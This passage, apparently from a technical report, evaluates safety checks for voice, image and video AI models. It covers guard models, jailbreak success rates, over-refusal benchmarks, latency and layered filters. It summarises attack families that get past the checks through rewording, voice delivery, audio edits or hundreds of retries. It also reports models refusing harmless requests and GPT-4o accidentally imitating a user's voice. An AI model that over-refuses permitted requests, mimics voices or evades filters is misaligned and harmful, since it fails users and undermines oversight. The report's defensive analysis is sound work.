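Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained SALMONN-Guard, a guard model based on Qwen2.5-Omni that takes in the recording and the typed question together. Its overall attack success rate is about 20% in the paper's abstract but 11.3% in the results table. On the conversations, it gave harmful answers in only 2.2% of cases. It raised no false alarms on 400 harmless recordings, but these tested only the suitability questions, so it is unknown how often it would refuse a harmless question about a conversation. The researchers compared the guard's own responses with Gemini's but didn't test the two working together.

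They blame Gemini's failures on safeguards that inspect only text, but they didn't test a guard that read a transcript of the recording. That omission matters most for the conversations, where the harm is in clearly spoken words. A check on the typed question alone would miss the harm, but the question and a transcript together would contain nearly everything a guard needs. A cascade's answering model would receive the same words, so it would be exposed to the same harm. A transcript check would fail most clearly on the background sounds, because the words in those recordings are harmless.

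### Who is speaking, and who is nearby

Sometimes a harmless question needs a different answer because of who asks it. In *VoxSafeBench*, for example, a child asks how to use a power drill. The model should recognise that the speaker is a child and suggest getting an adult, but GPT-4o-Audio directly answered every request of this kind.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the models had failed to recognise the child's voice or had recognised it and answered anyway. They first asked the models what they could hear. In a separate test, they added the missing information to the request as text, for example "The speaker is a child". The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro. To count as responding appropriately, the model had to mention the relevant fact and then warn the user or decline.

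| Relevant fact | Identified when asked (%) | Responded appropriately to sound (%) | Responded appropriately when told in writing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker is a child | 83.1 | 39.5 | 85.0 |
| The speaker is angry | 64.3 | 16.3 | 32.0 |
| The speaker's words are slurred | 92.5 | 76.1 | 92.0 |
| A child is nearby | 84.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 |

Gemini usually recognised a child's voice but often ignored it when answering. Qwen3-Omni identified 90.0% of the children's voices but responded appropriately to only 0.5% of the requests. All the models were reminded in writing that the voice and background might matter, so they might do worse in ordinary use. Anger was different, because Gemini rarely responded well even when the request described the speaker as angry.

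In these cases, transcription doesn't protect a cascade's answering model. The danger comes from information missing from the transcript, so the model would give a child the same instructions it would give an adult. A check on the transcript can't correct this, because the same words would be fine from another speaker.

A check on the transcript can also miss privacy risks. When someone asked about a sensitive subject while other people were talking nearby, GPT-4o-Audio answered directly 91.5% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro took the other people into account in 94.3% of cases, usually by giving a warning and then answering. A cascade couldn't account for them unless the recogniser transcribed their speech.

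Tone can also help a check rate how severe content is. Ivry and Watanabe tested whether audio models gave lower safety scores to more severe content. For hateful content, the models ordered about 71% of pairs of severity levels correctly with both the sound and the transcript, compared with 54% with the transcript alone. But adding sound didn't help every model, and it made Qwen2-Audio less sensitive to unsafe content.

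### When the sound makes alarming words harmless

A transcript can also make a harmless request look dangerous. Suppose a wrestling coach asks, "What's the quickest way to take him down?" A whistle, a cheering crowd and the thud of a mat would make the meaning fairly clear, but the transcript contains only the question. A transcript check might block the question, and a cascade's answering model might refuse it for the same reason.

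*AOR-Bench* tests this kind of over-refusal. The researchers wrote 50 background scenes in six settings, including kitchens, sports and emergencies, and paired each scene with ten alarming sentences. They varied the voice, emotion and speed to produce 3,000 recordings in total. In a sample, human raters judged 92.0% of the sentences harmful on their own, but 95.3% of the recordings harmless with the background sound.

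Twelve audio models received the complete recordings but still refused between 17.8% (Qwen2-Audio) and 66.2% (a version of Gemini 2.5) of the time. Every model refused less often when the researchers added a written description of the background. Telling GPT-Audio to reason about the scene before answering cut its refusals from 43.0% to 18.0%. The researchers reported this result only for the harmless recordings, so the instruction may also have made the model more willing to answer harmful requests.

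Background sound is weak evidence of intent, though, because a person with bad intentions can ask the same question in a real gym or play a recording of one. A check that became less strict whenever it detected gym sounds would be easy to evade.

The results from *AOR-Bench* and *VoxSafeBench* suggest that an operator could improve a transcript by adding notes such as "child speaking" or "sports crowd in background". These would give a text guard some of the missing information and, in a cascade, help the answering model too. The notes would be only as reliable as the model that wrote them. In *VoxSafeBench*, the best model identified 92.0% of children's voices but only 55.5% of unsafe background sounds. Labelling speakers also means inferring personal traits from their voices, which He and colleagues wanted systems to avoid unless a task requires it.

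### Checks that read only a caption

A check that reads only an image's caption has similar problems, probably worse ones, because captions leave out much more than transcripts do. In an image cascade, the answering model also receives only the caption, so it can't help with a harmful phrase or warn about a danger that the caption omits. In an end-to-end system, the answering model receives the image itself, so it may read the phrase or recognise the danger even though the check can't.

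Captions can also cause false alarms when they omit context. "A man holding a knife" sounds threatening if the caption leaves out that he is chopping onions. Text recognition can recover writing in the image that the caption omits, but a check that needs other details has to receive the image itself.

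## How well do checks at each position work, and what do they cost?

A good guard model that checks the answer text stops almost every harmful answer to a plainly worded spoken request. Attackers who can try many versions of a request still succeed most of the time, and the defences that resist them best also block many harmless requests. Two studies that ran several defences on the same spoken requests provide most of the evidence.

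### Filtering the answer or instructing the model

For *JALMBench*, Peng and colleagues attacked 12 audio models in eight ways, then repeated the tests with five defences. Two of these, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, filtered the answer text. The other three were safety prompts, which tell the model to reject harmful requests. Such a prompt is the alternative to a check that needs the fewest resources.

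The table gives average attack success rates, grouped by how many versions of each request the attacker prepared. The last column gives accuracy on a harmless spoken quiz. The paper's summary of the defences appears to list some attacks under the wrong names, so the grouping follows its more detailed results.

| Defence | Plain requests (%) | Five attacks, up to 18 versions (%) | Three attacks, 30 to 600 versions (%) | Average of all nine (%) | Quiz accuracy (%) |
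|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 37.3 | 91.8 | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| Llama Guard on the answer | 0.4 | 17.0 | 78.7 | 35.7 | 40.2 |
| Azure on the answer | 12.6 | 25.8 | 82.2 | 43.1 | 40.1 |
| JailbreakBench prompt | 11.9 | 26.4 | 83.1 | 43.7 | 38.1 |
| FigStep prompt | 9.2 | 24.4 | 77.8 | 40.5 | 38.0 |
| AdaShield prompt | 9.4 | 20.8 | 64.4 | 34.1 | 34.0 |

Llama Guard and the AdaShield prompt had about the same overall average, but Llama Guard did much better on plain requests and AdaShield did better against the most persistent attacks.

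Repetition probably explains much of Llama Guard's weakness against persistent attacks. On plain requests, it let through about 2% of the harmful answers. If each harmful answer independently had a 2% chance of getting through, an attacker who obtained 50 of them would have a 64% chance of getting at least one past the filter (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Real errors aren't independent, so the actual chance may differ.

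When a persistent attack still succeeded, it needed 118.6% more attempts on average against Llama Guard and 63.8% more against AdaShield. The extra attempts matter most to a service that can suspend an account after several are blocked.

Azure's weaker result on plain requests may reflect the categories it covers. The service scores text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and the researchers blocked only answers that scored above a chosen severity. But 141 of the 246 requests concern illegal acts, misinformation, high-risk uses or getting around safety measures, which don't clearly fit those categories.

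A safety prompt works only if the model follows it. The AdaShield prompt lowered the average attack success rate from 61.7% to 20.7% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only from 55.1% to 53.5% on GLM-4-Voice. Llama Guard lowered the rates to 27.2% and 43.1%, respectively.

Peng and colleagues recommend filtering answers because it barely affected quiz accuracy. But the quiz is a poor test of how often filters block harmless answers. The models were told to give only the correct choice, so the filters mostly checked answers such as "B", which contain almost nothing a filter could mistake for harmful content. A fair test would include long, harmless answers about medicines, crime or sex.

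The quiz is more informative about prompts because they can change how a model answers any question. The AdaShield prompt lowered GPT-4o-Audio's accuracy from 88.6% to 84.0%, and DiVA's much more, from 36.0% to 9.7%.

*JALMBench* has no results for a check on the incoming transcript. Peng and colleagues tried transcribing the requests but gave up because some attacks had edited the audio too heavily for an accurate transcript.

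### A guard on the incoming sound

In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) compared VoiceSHIELD-Small, a guard that receives the recording itself, with a safety prompt. They used ten open models and 200 JailbreakBench requests in synthetic speech, half harmful and half harmless. Feng also led the earlier study of emotional speech.

The researchers grouped attacks by the stage they act on. Wording attacks change what the speaker says, delivery attacks change how the speaker says it, and signal attacks edit the finished recording. The delivery and signal attacks used 20 recordings per request and counted as successful if any recording worked.

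| Requests | No defence (%) | Audio guard (%) | Safety prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Wording (average of three attacks) | 23.9 | 10.6 | 8.8 |
| Delivery | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| Signal | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
| Average of all six conditions | 24.5 | 16.5 | 6.4 |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

The guard had little effect on the delivery and signal attacks. This may be partly because its developers trained it only on English, while most of the recordings in the delivery attack were in other languages. The prompt worked much better than the guard against delivery and signal attacks, but only slightly better on average against the three wording attacks, and the guard did better on one of those. The prompt also made the models refuse almost half of the harmless requests, even though it included an instruction to answer harmless questions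 about sensitive topics normally.

*VoiceSHIELD-Small*, a paper from the voice AI company Emvo, reports that in the developers' own test, the guard caught 293 of 300 malicious clips and wrongly flagged one of 647 safe ones. The guard uses the encoder from a small version of Whisper. It averages the encoder's output over the whole recording into a single vector, and a small classifier turns that vector into a probability of harm. Whisper's decoder can write a transcript at the same time.

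The two tests contain very different material. The malicious clips in Emvo's test are attacks on voice agents, such as attempts to extract passwords or hidden instructions. Its safe clips include requests to set a timer or tell a joke. Professional voice actors recorded all the clips in studios. The harmful requests in JailbreakBench cover many other kinds of harm, and its harmless requests are harder to tell apart from the harmful ones.

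The guard lost accuracy on this material. By rough estimates, it caught a quarter of the plain harmful requests and wrongly blocked one in seven of the harmless ones. Feng and colleagues report that it blocked 46% of the 87 requests that every model ended up rejecting, or about 40 of the 200. Judging by how much the individual models' refusal rates rose, around 15 of those 40 were harmless, though the rises for different models don't quite agree.

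The prompt was also clearly better in some cases that the averages don't show. With the prompt, MiDashengLM had an attack success rate of 10.7% and refused 14% of harmless requests, compared with 21.3% and 22% with the guard. The choice was harder for Voxtral Small. The prompt cut its attack success rate to 17.2%, compared with 31.3% with the guard, but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 51%, compared with 14% with the guard. The prompt also made one of the wording attacks on Voxtral Small more successful.

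These comparisons don't show whether it is better to check the request or the answer. Llama Guard did far better checking answers to plain requests than VoiceSHIELD did checking recordings, but the two guards differ in size, training and purpose. To isolate the effect of position, researchers would need to run equally capable guards at both positions on the same requests.

### What the refusals would mean in practice

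Harmful requests are usually a small minority, so a modest rise in the refusal rate for harmless requests can affect many people. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and the harmful ones are spread evenly across the six conditions in the ten-model study. Adding the guard reduces the expected number of harmful answers by 8, from 24.5 to 16.5, but increases the expected number of refused harmless requests by about 1,350, from 1,693 to 3,039.

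The number of extra refusals for each attack stopped is

*b*(1 − *p*) / (*a* × *p*),

where *a* is the fall in the attack success rate, *b* is the rise in the benign refusal rate and *p* is the share of requests that are harmful. For the guard, *a* is 0.080 and *b* is 0.136. At *p* = 0.01, the result is 168 extra refusals for each attack stopped. In the study itself, where half of the requests were harmful, it is only 1.7. The safety prompt stops about 18 more attacks than no defence at all and refuses about 2,870 more harmless requests, or 159 for each attack.

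These figures overstate how often harmless requests would be refused in ordinary use. The researchers chose harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and few people ask a voice assistant for such things. One example, from the instructions for judging refusals, is a request for a story whose main character uses heroin.

If instead 5% of the 9,900 harmless requests touch on such topics, and the guard's 13.6-point increase applies only to those 495, it causes about 67 extra refusals. If it also wrongly blocks the other 9,405 at the rate in Emvo's own test, about one in 650, that adds around 14. The total is about 80 extra refusals, or 10 for each attack stopped. The 5% is an assumption, and Emvo's rate comes from clean studio recordings, so the true number could be well above 80.

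The benefit depends on the mix of requests too. If all 100 harmful requests were plain, the guard would stop about 3, not 8.

An operator therefore needs to measure over-refusal separately on ordinary traffic and on harmless requests about sensitive topics. The operator can use the first rate to estimate how many people the check affects and the second to see who they are. They may include people asking about drug interactions, sexual health or a crime they have suffered.

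*AudioGuard* has the same limitation as a guide to everyday use. Half of the 8,550 English items in its content test are unsafe, and half are harmless items that Kang and colleagues chose for their difficulty. This mix is good for comparing guards, but the share of false alarms would be lower in normal conversation.

### Guards for sound, images and video

Two unrelated safety systems are called OmniGuard. One is a guard model that accepts text, images, video and audio (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025, *OMNIGUARD*). The other reads a model's internal activations. Its developers later renamed it MultiGuard, so this report calls it MultiGuard below.

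Zhu, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni on more than 210,000 examples to give a safety verdict, the type of violation and a written reason. The table shows F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the resulting 7-billion-parameter guard and for the same model before this training.

| Material | Before guard training | OmniGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 66.6 | 77.2 |
| Images | 56.3 | 74.9 |
| Video | 66.5 | 81.4 |
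| Synthetic speech | 78.8 | 87.8 |
| MuTox (audio labelled for toxicity) | 30.8 | 43.7 |

The training helped everywhere, but OmniGuard's F1 on MuTox was only 43.7, even though its accuracy was 75.4%. Accuracy can be this much higher than F1 when toxic clips are uncommon. Suppose 15 of 100 clips are toxic, and a guard catches 10 of them but also flags 20 harmless ones. It classifies 75 clips correctly, but its F1 is only 44 because two out of three warnings are false. A guard like that might be useful for choosing recordings for human review, but it would be a poor choice for ending calls automatically.

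Training the guard to write reasons improved its average F1 by only 1.2 to 2.1 points on inputs of a single type. It helped more when the input combined text with sound, pictures or video. Training on verdicts alone made the guard less accurate on two of the three tests with combined inputs, while training with reasons made it more accurate on all three.

Zhu and colleagues also trained versions that each left out one type of input, then tested them on that type. They report an average F1 of 79.4 on the missing type, compared with 81.8 on types included in training. Both averages seem to exclude audio. With audio, they are 75.8 and 77.5, so the gap is still small. Leaving audio out of training barely changed F1 on audio (65.1 without it, 64.6 with it). These results fit the evidence that refusals of speech and text share mechanisms inside the backbone.

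A guard also has to suit the type of content it checks. Meta built Llama Guard 3 Vision to classify conversations about images. When given images alone in the same tests, it classified every image as safe and scored 0.

In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a guard that judges the request and the answer together and writes out its reasons. When judging requests, the 7-billion-parameter version had an average F1 of 82.0 on text, 92.4 on images, 81.2 on video and 86.0 on audio. When judging answers, it scored 75.0 on text, 70.6 on image conversations and 87.8 on audio.

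Some of these scores are less impressive than they look. Four of the five image datasets used to test requests also supplied training examples. On audio requests, the general-purpose Qwen3-Omni scored 83.6 without guard training, only 2.4 points behind OmniGuard. Both models scored almost 100 on spoken requests from AdvBench, but those requests are all harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100. On MuTox, Zhu and colleagues report 45.4 for their guard, close to OmniGuard's score.

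A guard that follows events over time has a clearer advantage on video. The researchers tested image guards on 16 still frames from each clip and counted the clip as flagged if the guard flagged any frame. On surveillance footage of crimes, Llama Guard 4 scored 8.2 and an older image guard, GuardReasoner-VL, scored 76.1, compared with 89.9 for GuardReasoner-Omni. However, recognising a crime in footage is a different task from recognising a request for help committing one.

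### Reading the model's own activations

MultiGuard, which Verma, Hines and colleagues describe in *OMNIGUARD* (2025), avoids running a second large model. They first find the internal representations that are most alike when the same content appears in different languages or types of input, then train a small classifier on them to recognise harmful requests. They report that it works on text, images and audio, including languages with little training data, and that it is more accurate and faster than standard guard models.

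The check is fast because it reuses activations that the answering model computes anyway, adding only a small classifier. It can also return a result before the model writes anything.

However, the operator needs access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't give outside developers. The classifier's accuracy also depends on the underlying model. If the encoder loses a word or the backbone doesn't recognise an object, the classifier can't detect it.

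Further training of the model may be a bigger problem. In the text models Cao and colleagues studied, classifiers that read the activations just before the answer became much less reliable after fine-tuning. Classifiers that read the activations at the end of the request lost less reliability, but even before fine-tuning they missed many harmful requests from unfamiliar datasets. These classifiers therefore need to be tested on new kinds of requests, and retested after every model update.

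### How long the user waits

*OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025), a collection of attacks and defences for image models, notes that checks outside the model are easy to attach to different models but may take extra time. This delay can make some checks impractical in spoken conversation. GPT-4o could respond to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, so a check that added a third of a second would roughly double the wait.

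| Check | What has to happen first | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Audio guard on the request | One pass over the recording | 0.09 to 0.14 seconds |
| Text guard on a transcript | Transcription, then the guard | 0.25 to 0.32 seconds |
| Classifier on activations | The model's normal processing of the request | Very little extra |
| Guard that writes reasons | About 177 tokens of reasoning and verdict | 3 to 4 seconds |
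| Guard on the complete answer | The whole answer, then the guard | More than 5 seconds |

The audio guard figures come from Emvo's measurements on a mid-range graphics processor and from the ten-model study. The transcript figure is Emvo's estimate for a small version of Whisper followed by a text classifier. Emvo sells voice products and presents its guard as the faster option, but the estimate seems reasonable for models of that size.

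The last two figures are rougher. In the ten-model study, requests that every model answered took 5.4 seconds on average to produce 276 tokens, or about 52 tokens a second. A guard generating tokens at that speed would take 3.4 seconds to produce the average GuardReasoner-Omni verdict. The developers had already shortened those verdicts from about 280 tokens by rewarding brief reasoning, with no loss of accuracy.

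An operator can hide some of this delay by checking the request while the model prepares its answer and holding back the first sound until the check finishes. A fast audio guard might then add no noticeable delay. A check on the answer can inspect it in pieces as it arrives, but the user may hear part of a harmful answer before the system interrupts it.

A check can also save time. Feng and colleagues found that for requests that every model rejected, the average total time fell from 2.8 seconds without a defence to 2.0 seconds with the guard, because a blocked request never reaches the model. Both totals include time for the judge that scored the experiment, which a real product wouldn't need. Without the judge, the times are 2.1 and 1.3 seconds.

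The safety prompt may not have made ordinary answers faster, even though they averaged 4.1 seconds with it and 5.4 seconds without a defence. The 4.1-second average covers only the two requests that all ten models still answered with the prompt in place, while the 5.4-second average covers 23.

Published delays are also hard to compare because the systems run in different places. Kang and colleagues ran their own guards on a local graphics processor but reached Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio over the internet, so the commercial models' times include network delay.

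### Why two checks may be little better than one

A second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Two guards that read the same transcript will often make the same mistake, because neither can recover a word that the speech recogniser got wrong.

Suppose each of two text guards misses 20% of harmful requests. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss only 4% (0.20 × 0.20). Now suppose the recogniser garbles the important word in 10% of the requests, so both guards miss all of those. To miss 20% overall, each guard must miss about 11% of the correctly transcribed requests. Even if those remaining misses are unrelated, the share that both guards miss is

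0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11² ≈ 0.11.

The second guard has reduced the misses from 20% to 11%, and adding more text guards could never bring them below 10%.

A second guard can still add false alarms. If two guards each wrongly block 5% of harmless requests and their mistakes are unrelated, together they block almost 10%. Two guards on one transcript could therefore nearly double the false alarms while removing less than half of the misses.

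Checks that use different material should do better. AudioGuard combines a guard that checks for harmful sounds, such as a scream, with a speech recogniser and a text guard that check for harmful speech, such as a spoken threat. SALMONN-Guard takes both the recording and the typed question as input, so it can judge them in combination.

A check on the request also works well alongside a check on the answer. For example, if a separate recogniser transcribes "lethal" as "legal", the check on the request may miss the problem, but a check on the answer could still catch an end-to-end model describing a lethal dose.

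Neither of the two broad comparisons tested combinations of defences. Peng and colleagues call layered defences essential but ran each defence separately. Their results allow a rough estimate for Llama Guard and the AdaShield prompt together. The average attack success rate would be about 24% if the two defences failed independently within each type of attack, or about 30% if the pair only matched the better defence in each case. Either would improve on the 34.1% for AdaShield alone, but the persistent attacks would still usually succeed.

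### How companies arrange their checks

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's voice mode in 2024, it placed text checks on the input and output of an end-to-end model. It transcribed the user's and the model's speech, ran its existing moderation classifier on both transcripts, and blocked the output in certain high-severity categories. For erotic or violent language, the transcript of the request alone could trigger a block. Another classifier monitored the generated voice.

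This arrangement let OpenAI reuse its existing text classifier, but the check had the same limits as any transcript check. OpenAI acknowledged that its moderation could cause over-refusal in non-English conversations.

GPT-Live, which replaced that system in July 2026, also has checks on both inputs and outputs. OpenAI says it designed these protections to match those for its text models, with some additions for voice. It doesn't say whether the checks use transcripts, sound or activations, or give their error rates or delays. The launch tests measured how safely the models responded, so they don't show how accurate or fast the checks are.

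When GPT-Live passes a request to another model, that model's safeguards apply too. For biological and chemical risks, OpenAI also monitors the conversation with automated systems, which can interrupt and end a call.

The company can take action against individual users and make the service worse for those who repeatedly abuse it. These measures address the weakness that persistent attacks exploited in *JALMBench*, where the attacker could try up to 600 versions of a request without losing access. They are less useful against someone who runs an open model on their own computer.

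Alibaba filters the text that Qwen3-Omni is about to speak, and Google similarly puts safeguards around Gemini. Outside testers usually can't tell a commercial model's own refusals from blocks by a separate check, so they can't easily measure how much each layer contributes.

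## What has to be checked when the model itself speaks or draws?

A model that generates its own speech also produces the voice and every other sound, so its output can be unsafe even when the words are not. The operator has little time to step in, since the user may already be listening while the model is still generating. Pictures are easier to hold back until a check finishes, but the operator can't predict everything a picture will show by checking the written request.

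### How long to hold back the sound

In a cascade, the text model writes much faster than anyone speaks. At 52 tokens a second, the speed in the ten-model study of audio attacks, a ten-word sentence takes about a quarter of a second to write and about four seconds to read aloud. The operator can check each sentence while the user listens to the previous one, so only the first check adds to the wait. The synthesiser then reads the approved text in a voice the operator chose in advance. It normally does not receive the user's recording, so it cannot copy the user's voice.

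Many end-to-end models also generate their answer as text slightly before the sound, and a good filter on that text can stop almost all harmful answers to plain requests. A check on the voice itself has to wait for some sound. Suppose the check needs two seconds of speech and another 0.1 seconds to produce a result, the model starts producing sound 0.3 seconds after the user stops talking, and the voice is wrong from the first word.

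| How the system handles the sound | User waits (seconds) | User hears before the cut-off (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Generates at speaking pace, plays at once | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Generates at speaking pace, waits for the check | 2.4 | 0 |
| Generates four times faster, plays at once | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Generates four times faster, waits for the check | 0.9 | 0 |

For the waiting rows, the first column gives the delay for a normal answer that passes the check. If the model generates speech at speaking pace, the operator has to choose between letting the user hear about five words in the wrong voice and starting every answer two seconds late. Faster generation improves both options. However, a full-duplex model like GPT-Live probably can't generate speech far ahead, because it has to adjust to what the user says while it is talking.

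A voice that changes halfway through an answer is harder to catch. If the check examines separate two-second blocks and needs a full block of the new voice, it can't detect a change that comes just after a block begins until the next block ends. A user listening without delay then hears up to 4.1 seconds of the wrong voice. Rerunning the check every half-second on the latest two seconds cuts this to 2.6 seconds. If the system also delays playback by 2.1 seconds, the user hears at most half a second.

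### When the words are fine and the voice isn't

During testing of GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI found rare cases in which the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. In one recording, it shouted "No!" and then continued in a voice like the tester's. A transcript of such a reply could be harmless.

GPT-4o's normal voice depends on a similar ability. Its system message contained a sample of the chosen voice, and OpenAI trained the model on ideal answers spoken in that voice. A model that can copy one recorded voice can presumably copy another, including the user's, so training may make the mistake rare without removing the ability.

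OpenAI therefore added a classifier that compares the generated voice with the approved one while the model is speaking. If they don't match, the system blocks the output and ends the conversation. The tests included other system voices, a variety of human voices and clips in which GPT-4o had copied a voice from its input. The classifier caught every meaningful deviation in the tests (a recall of 1.0). Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so 4% to 5% of its alarms were false.

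Those figures cover whole conversations, so they don't show how much of the wrong voice a user would hear before the conversation was cut off. Precision also depends on how common wrong voices are in the test. If half of the English test conversations contained one, a precision of 0.96 would mean false alarms in about 4% of the normal conversations. At that rate, in a service where one conversation in 10,000 contained a wrong voice, the classifier would cut off more than 400 normal conversations for every real case. OpenAI is unlikely to have launched a product that did this, so the true false-alarm rate is probably much lower, but the published precision can't confirm it.

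Music creates a similar problem for transcripts. A song could be recognised from its lyrics in a transcript, but a hummed melody would be missed because it has no words. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for copyrighted material, adapted some of its text filters to spoken conversations and built other filters to block any output containing music. For the first limited release of the voice mode, it also instructed the model not to sing. These measures are blunt, since a filter that blocks all music also blocks original songs the model makes up.

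Content that is acceptable as text may not be acceptable as speech, even when a transcript captures every word. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech partly because it can be more evocative than the same words in text. An operator who reuses a text filter for speech may therefore need stricter settings.

### What changed with the voice models of 2026

The July 2026 system card for GPT-Live contains much less about these risks. OpenAI had testers try impersonation with all system-level checks switched off. It reports that the models complied with its policies on voice cloning and impersonation "by default", and it concentrated on other problems, such as sexual content and emotional reliance. The card gives no error rates for a voice-matching classifier and doesn't mention music.

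This is encouraging evidence about users who deliberately ask for an imitation, but weaker evidence about accidental imitations, which testers could easily miss. If a model accidentally imitated the user's voice in one conversation out of 10,000, a team that held 1,000 conversations would have about a 90% chance of never hearing it (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90).

The list of approved voices is also no longer short and fixed. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* announced custom voices for developers. A voice-matching check can still work if it has a reference recording for each custom voice, but it can't detect that a reference is an unauthorised copy of someone's voice, because the output would still match it. So someone has to check for the speaker's consent when the developer registers the voice.

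Video with sound needs checks on several kinds of output. For its video generator Sora 2, OpenAI ran safety models on the prompt, frames of the finished video, a transcript of the audio and a written description of the scene. The frames and transcript cover what the video shows and what people in it say, but neither would reveal that a character speaks in a real person's voice.

### A written prompt or a model that draws

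ChatGPT used to create pictures in two steps. Its text model wrote a prompt, and DALL·E 3, a separate image generator, drew a picture from it. An operator could read exactly what the generator would receive, as with the transcript in a cascade.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes a different design, in which image generation is part of GPT-4o itself. The model can transform pictures the user uploads and use all its knowledge when drawing, so a single written prompt may no longer contain everything that shapes the image.

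| Protection | Text model with a separate generator | Model that draws by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing in conversation | The text model can decline to write a prompt, or write a safer one | The model can decline, or draw something safer |
| Blocking the prompt | The check can read everything the generator receives, unless it also takes pictures | The check may miss what comes from uploaded pictures or the model's own interpretation |
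| Classifying the finished image | Possible before the user sees it | Possible before the user sees it |

In OpenAI's 2025 tests, letting the chat model refuse requests reduced unsafe output but increased over-refusal. The company built an automated test from thousands of conversations in which testers had tried to get around GPT-4o's safeguards. With checks on prompts and images alone, the system produced unsafe output 4.5% of the time and over-refused 5.9% of the time. When the chat model could also refuse, the rate of unsafe output fell by about a third, to 2.9%, but over-refusal more than doubled, to 14.4%.

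### Checking the prompt and the picture

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes the safety checks in a later product, released in April 2026. Classifiers first assess the request. OpenAI calls a rejection at this stage an "upstream refusal", although a separate check makes the decision. If the request passes, a second safety model, which can reason about both text and images, examines everything sent to the image generator. It also examines the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI can therefore still inspect the generator's input, even though it no longer uses the old two-step design.

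OpenAI tested these protections with prompts it had designed to produce forbidden images. An automated grader judged ten times whether each image broke the rules, and OpenAI used the consensus. It then worked out which of the forbidden images each check would have caught. The standard mode draws straight away, while "thinking" mode first reasons about the request and can search the web.

| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
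|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by both checks | 469 | 173 |
| Caught only by the image check | 129 | 184 |
| Caught only by the prompt check | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

In standard mode, the image check caught 87.3% of the forbidden images and the prompt check caught 77.2%. Together they caught 96.1%. Adding the prompt check to the image check cut the number of missed images from 87 to 27.

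The two checks also made largely different mistakes. If their misses had been unrelated, about 20 forbidden images would have got past both checks in standard mode and 56 in thinking mode, close to the actual 27 and 58. This is good evidence for combining checks that inspect different material. A picture of a man in handcuffs may look unremarkable unless you know from the prompt that he is a real politician who was never arrested. A generator can also add something objectionable that wasn't in the prompt.

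Thinking mode produced far fewer forbidden images because OpenAI had trained the model to turn harmful requests into safe pictures. But the checks caught a smaller share of those that remained. Together they caught 87.5%, and the prompt check alone caught only 47.8%. The remaining forbidden images probably came from more innocent-looking prompts, since the obvious cases had likely disappeared. The model may also have added more of the content itself. The two modes were almost equally safe overall, with about 0.9% and 0.8% of all generated images both forbidden and missed by the checks.

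The grader could make both modes look safer than they are. If the grader and the image check both miss the same kind of harm, the test counts images containing that harm as safe.

Other companies' generators also differ in whether they change a harmful request or block it. *A Safety Report*, a 2026 comparison of commercial models, tested Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on a public benchmark, T2ISafety. Nano Banana Pro tended to alter prompts to produce safer pictures, and 52% of its results were safe. Seedream relied more on blocking, and 40% of its results were safe. When a request got past Seedream's filters, the picture was often highly toxic or disturbing. Two products are too few to show which method is better, but they illustrate the danger of putting a filter in front of a generator that will draw almost anything.

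### Answers written inside pictures

If a user asks an image generator for a diagram or an infographic, the answer may appear only as words inside the picture, where a filter on the model's text output won't detect it.

OpenAI tested whether Images 2.0 could produce infographics that would help a novice make dangerous biological or chemical substances. A bioweapons expert judged that a limited number were accurate enough to help. In response, OpenAI wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images and applied it to everything that enters or leaves the generator. It tested the safety model on 772 such images and reports recall and precision comparable to those of its text systems, but does not give the figures.

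For the next version, OpenAI gave its two new image models, Sunburst and Flare, existing biology and cybersecurity questions and graded the final answers they drew. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports that neither model reached OpenAI's threshold for high risk in either field, but the company still kept the biological safeguards.

### How many unsafe images still get through?

Images 2.5, released in September 2026, also checks uploaded pictures and prompts together to catch malicious edits. Checking them together matters because an instruction like "put him in this photograph" means little without the two pictures it refers to.

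In OpenAI's tests with hostile prompts, Sunburst showed the user an unsafe image 1.09% of the time and Flare 1.41%, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant. The system card for Images 2.0 had reported a lower rate for that model, about 0.9%, so the rate seems to depend on the choice of prompts or the grading.

The totals conceal large differences between subjects. These are Sunburst's results for some of them.

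| Type of prompt | Safe image (%) | Blocked (%) | Unsafe image shown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 |
| Violence and gore | 83.1 | 16.3 | 0.64 |
| Self-harm | 76.6 | 22.3 | 1.13 |
| Political content | 90.4 | 9.2 | 0.35 |
| Violent and non-violent wrongdoing | 86.9 | 10.2 | 2.86 |

The system usually produced a safe picture for violence prompts but relied almost entirely on blocking for sexual content, so a failure of the checks would matter much more for sexual content. Some of the categories are small. On wrongdoing, the gap between Sunburst's 2.86% and Images 2.0's 2.45% corresponds to one image, with 7 and 6 unsafe images respectively out of 245 prompts.

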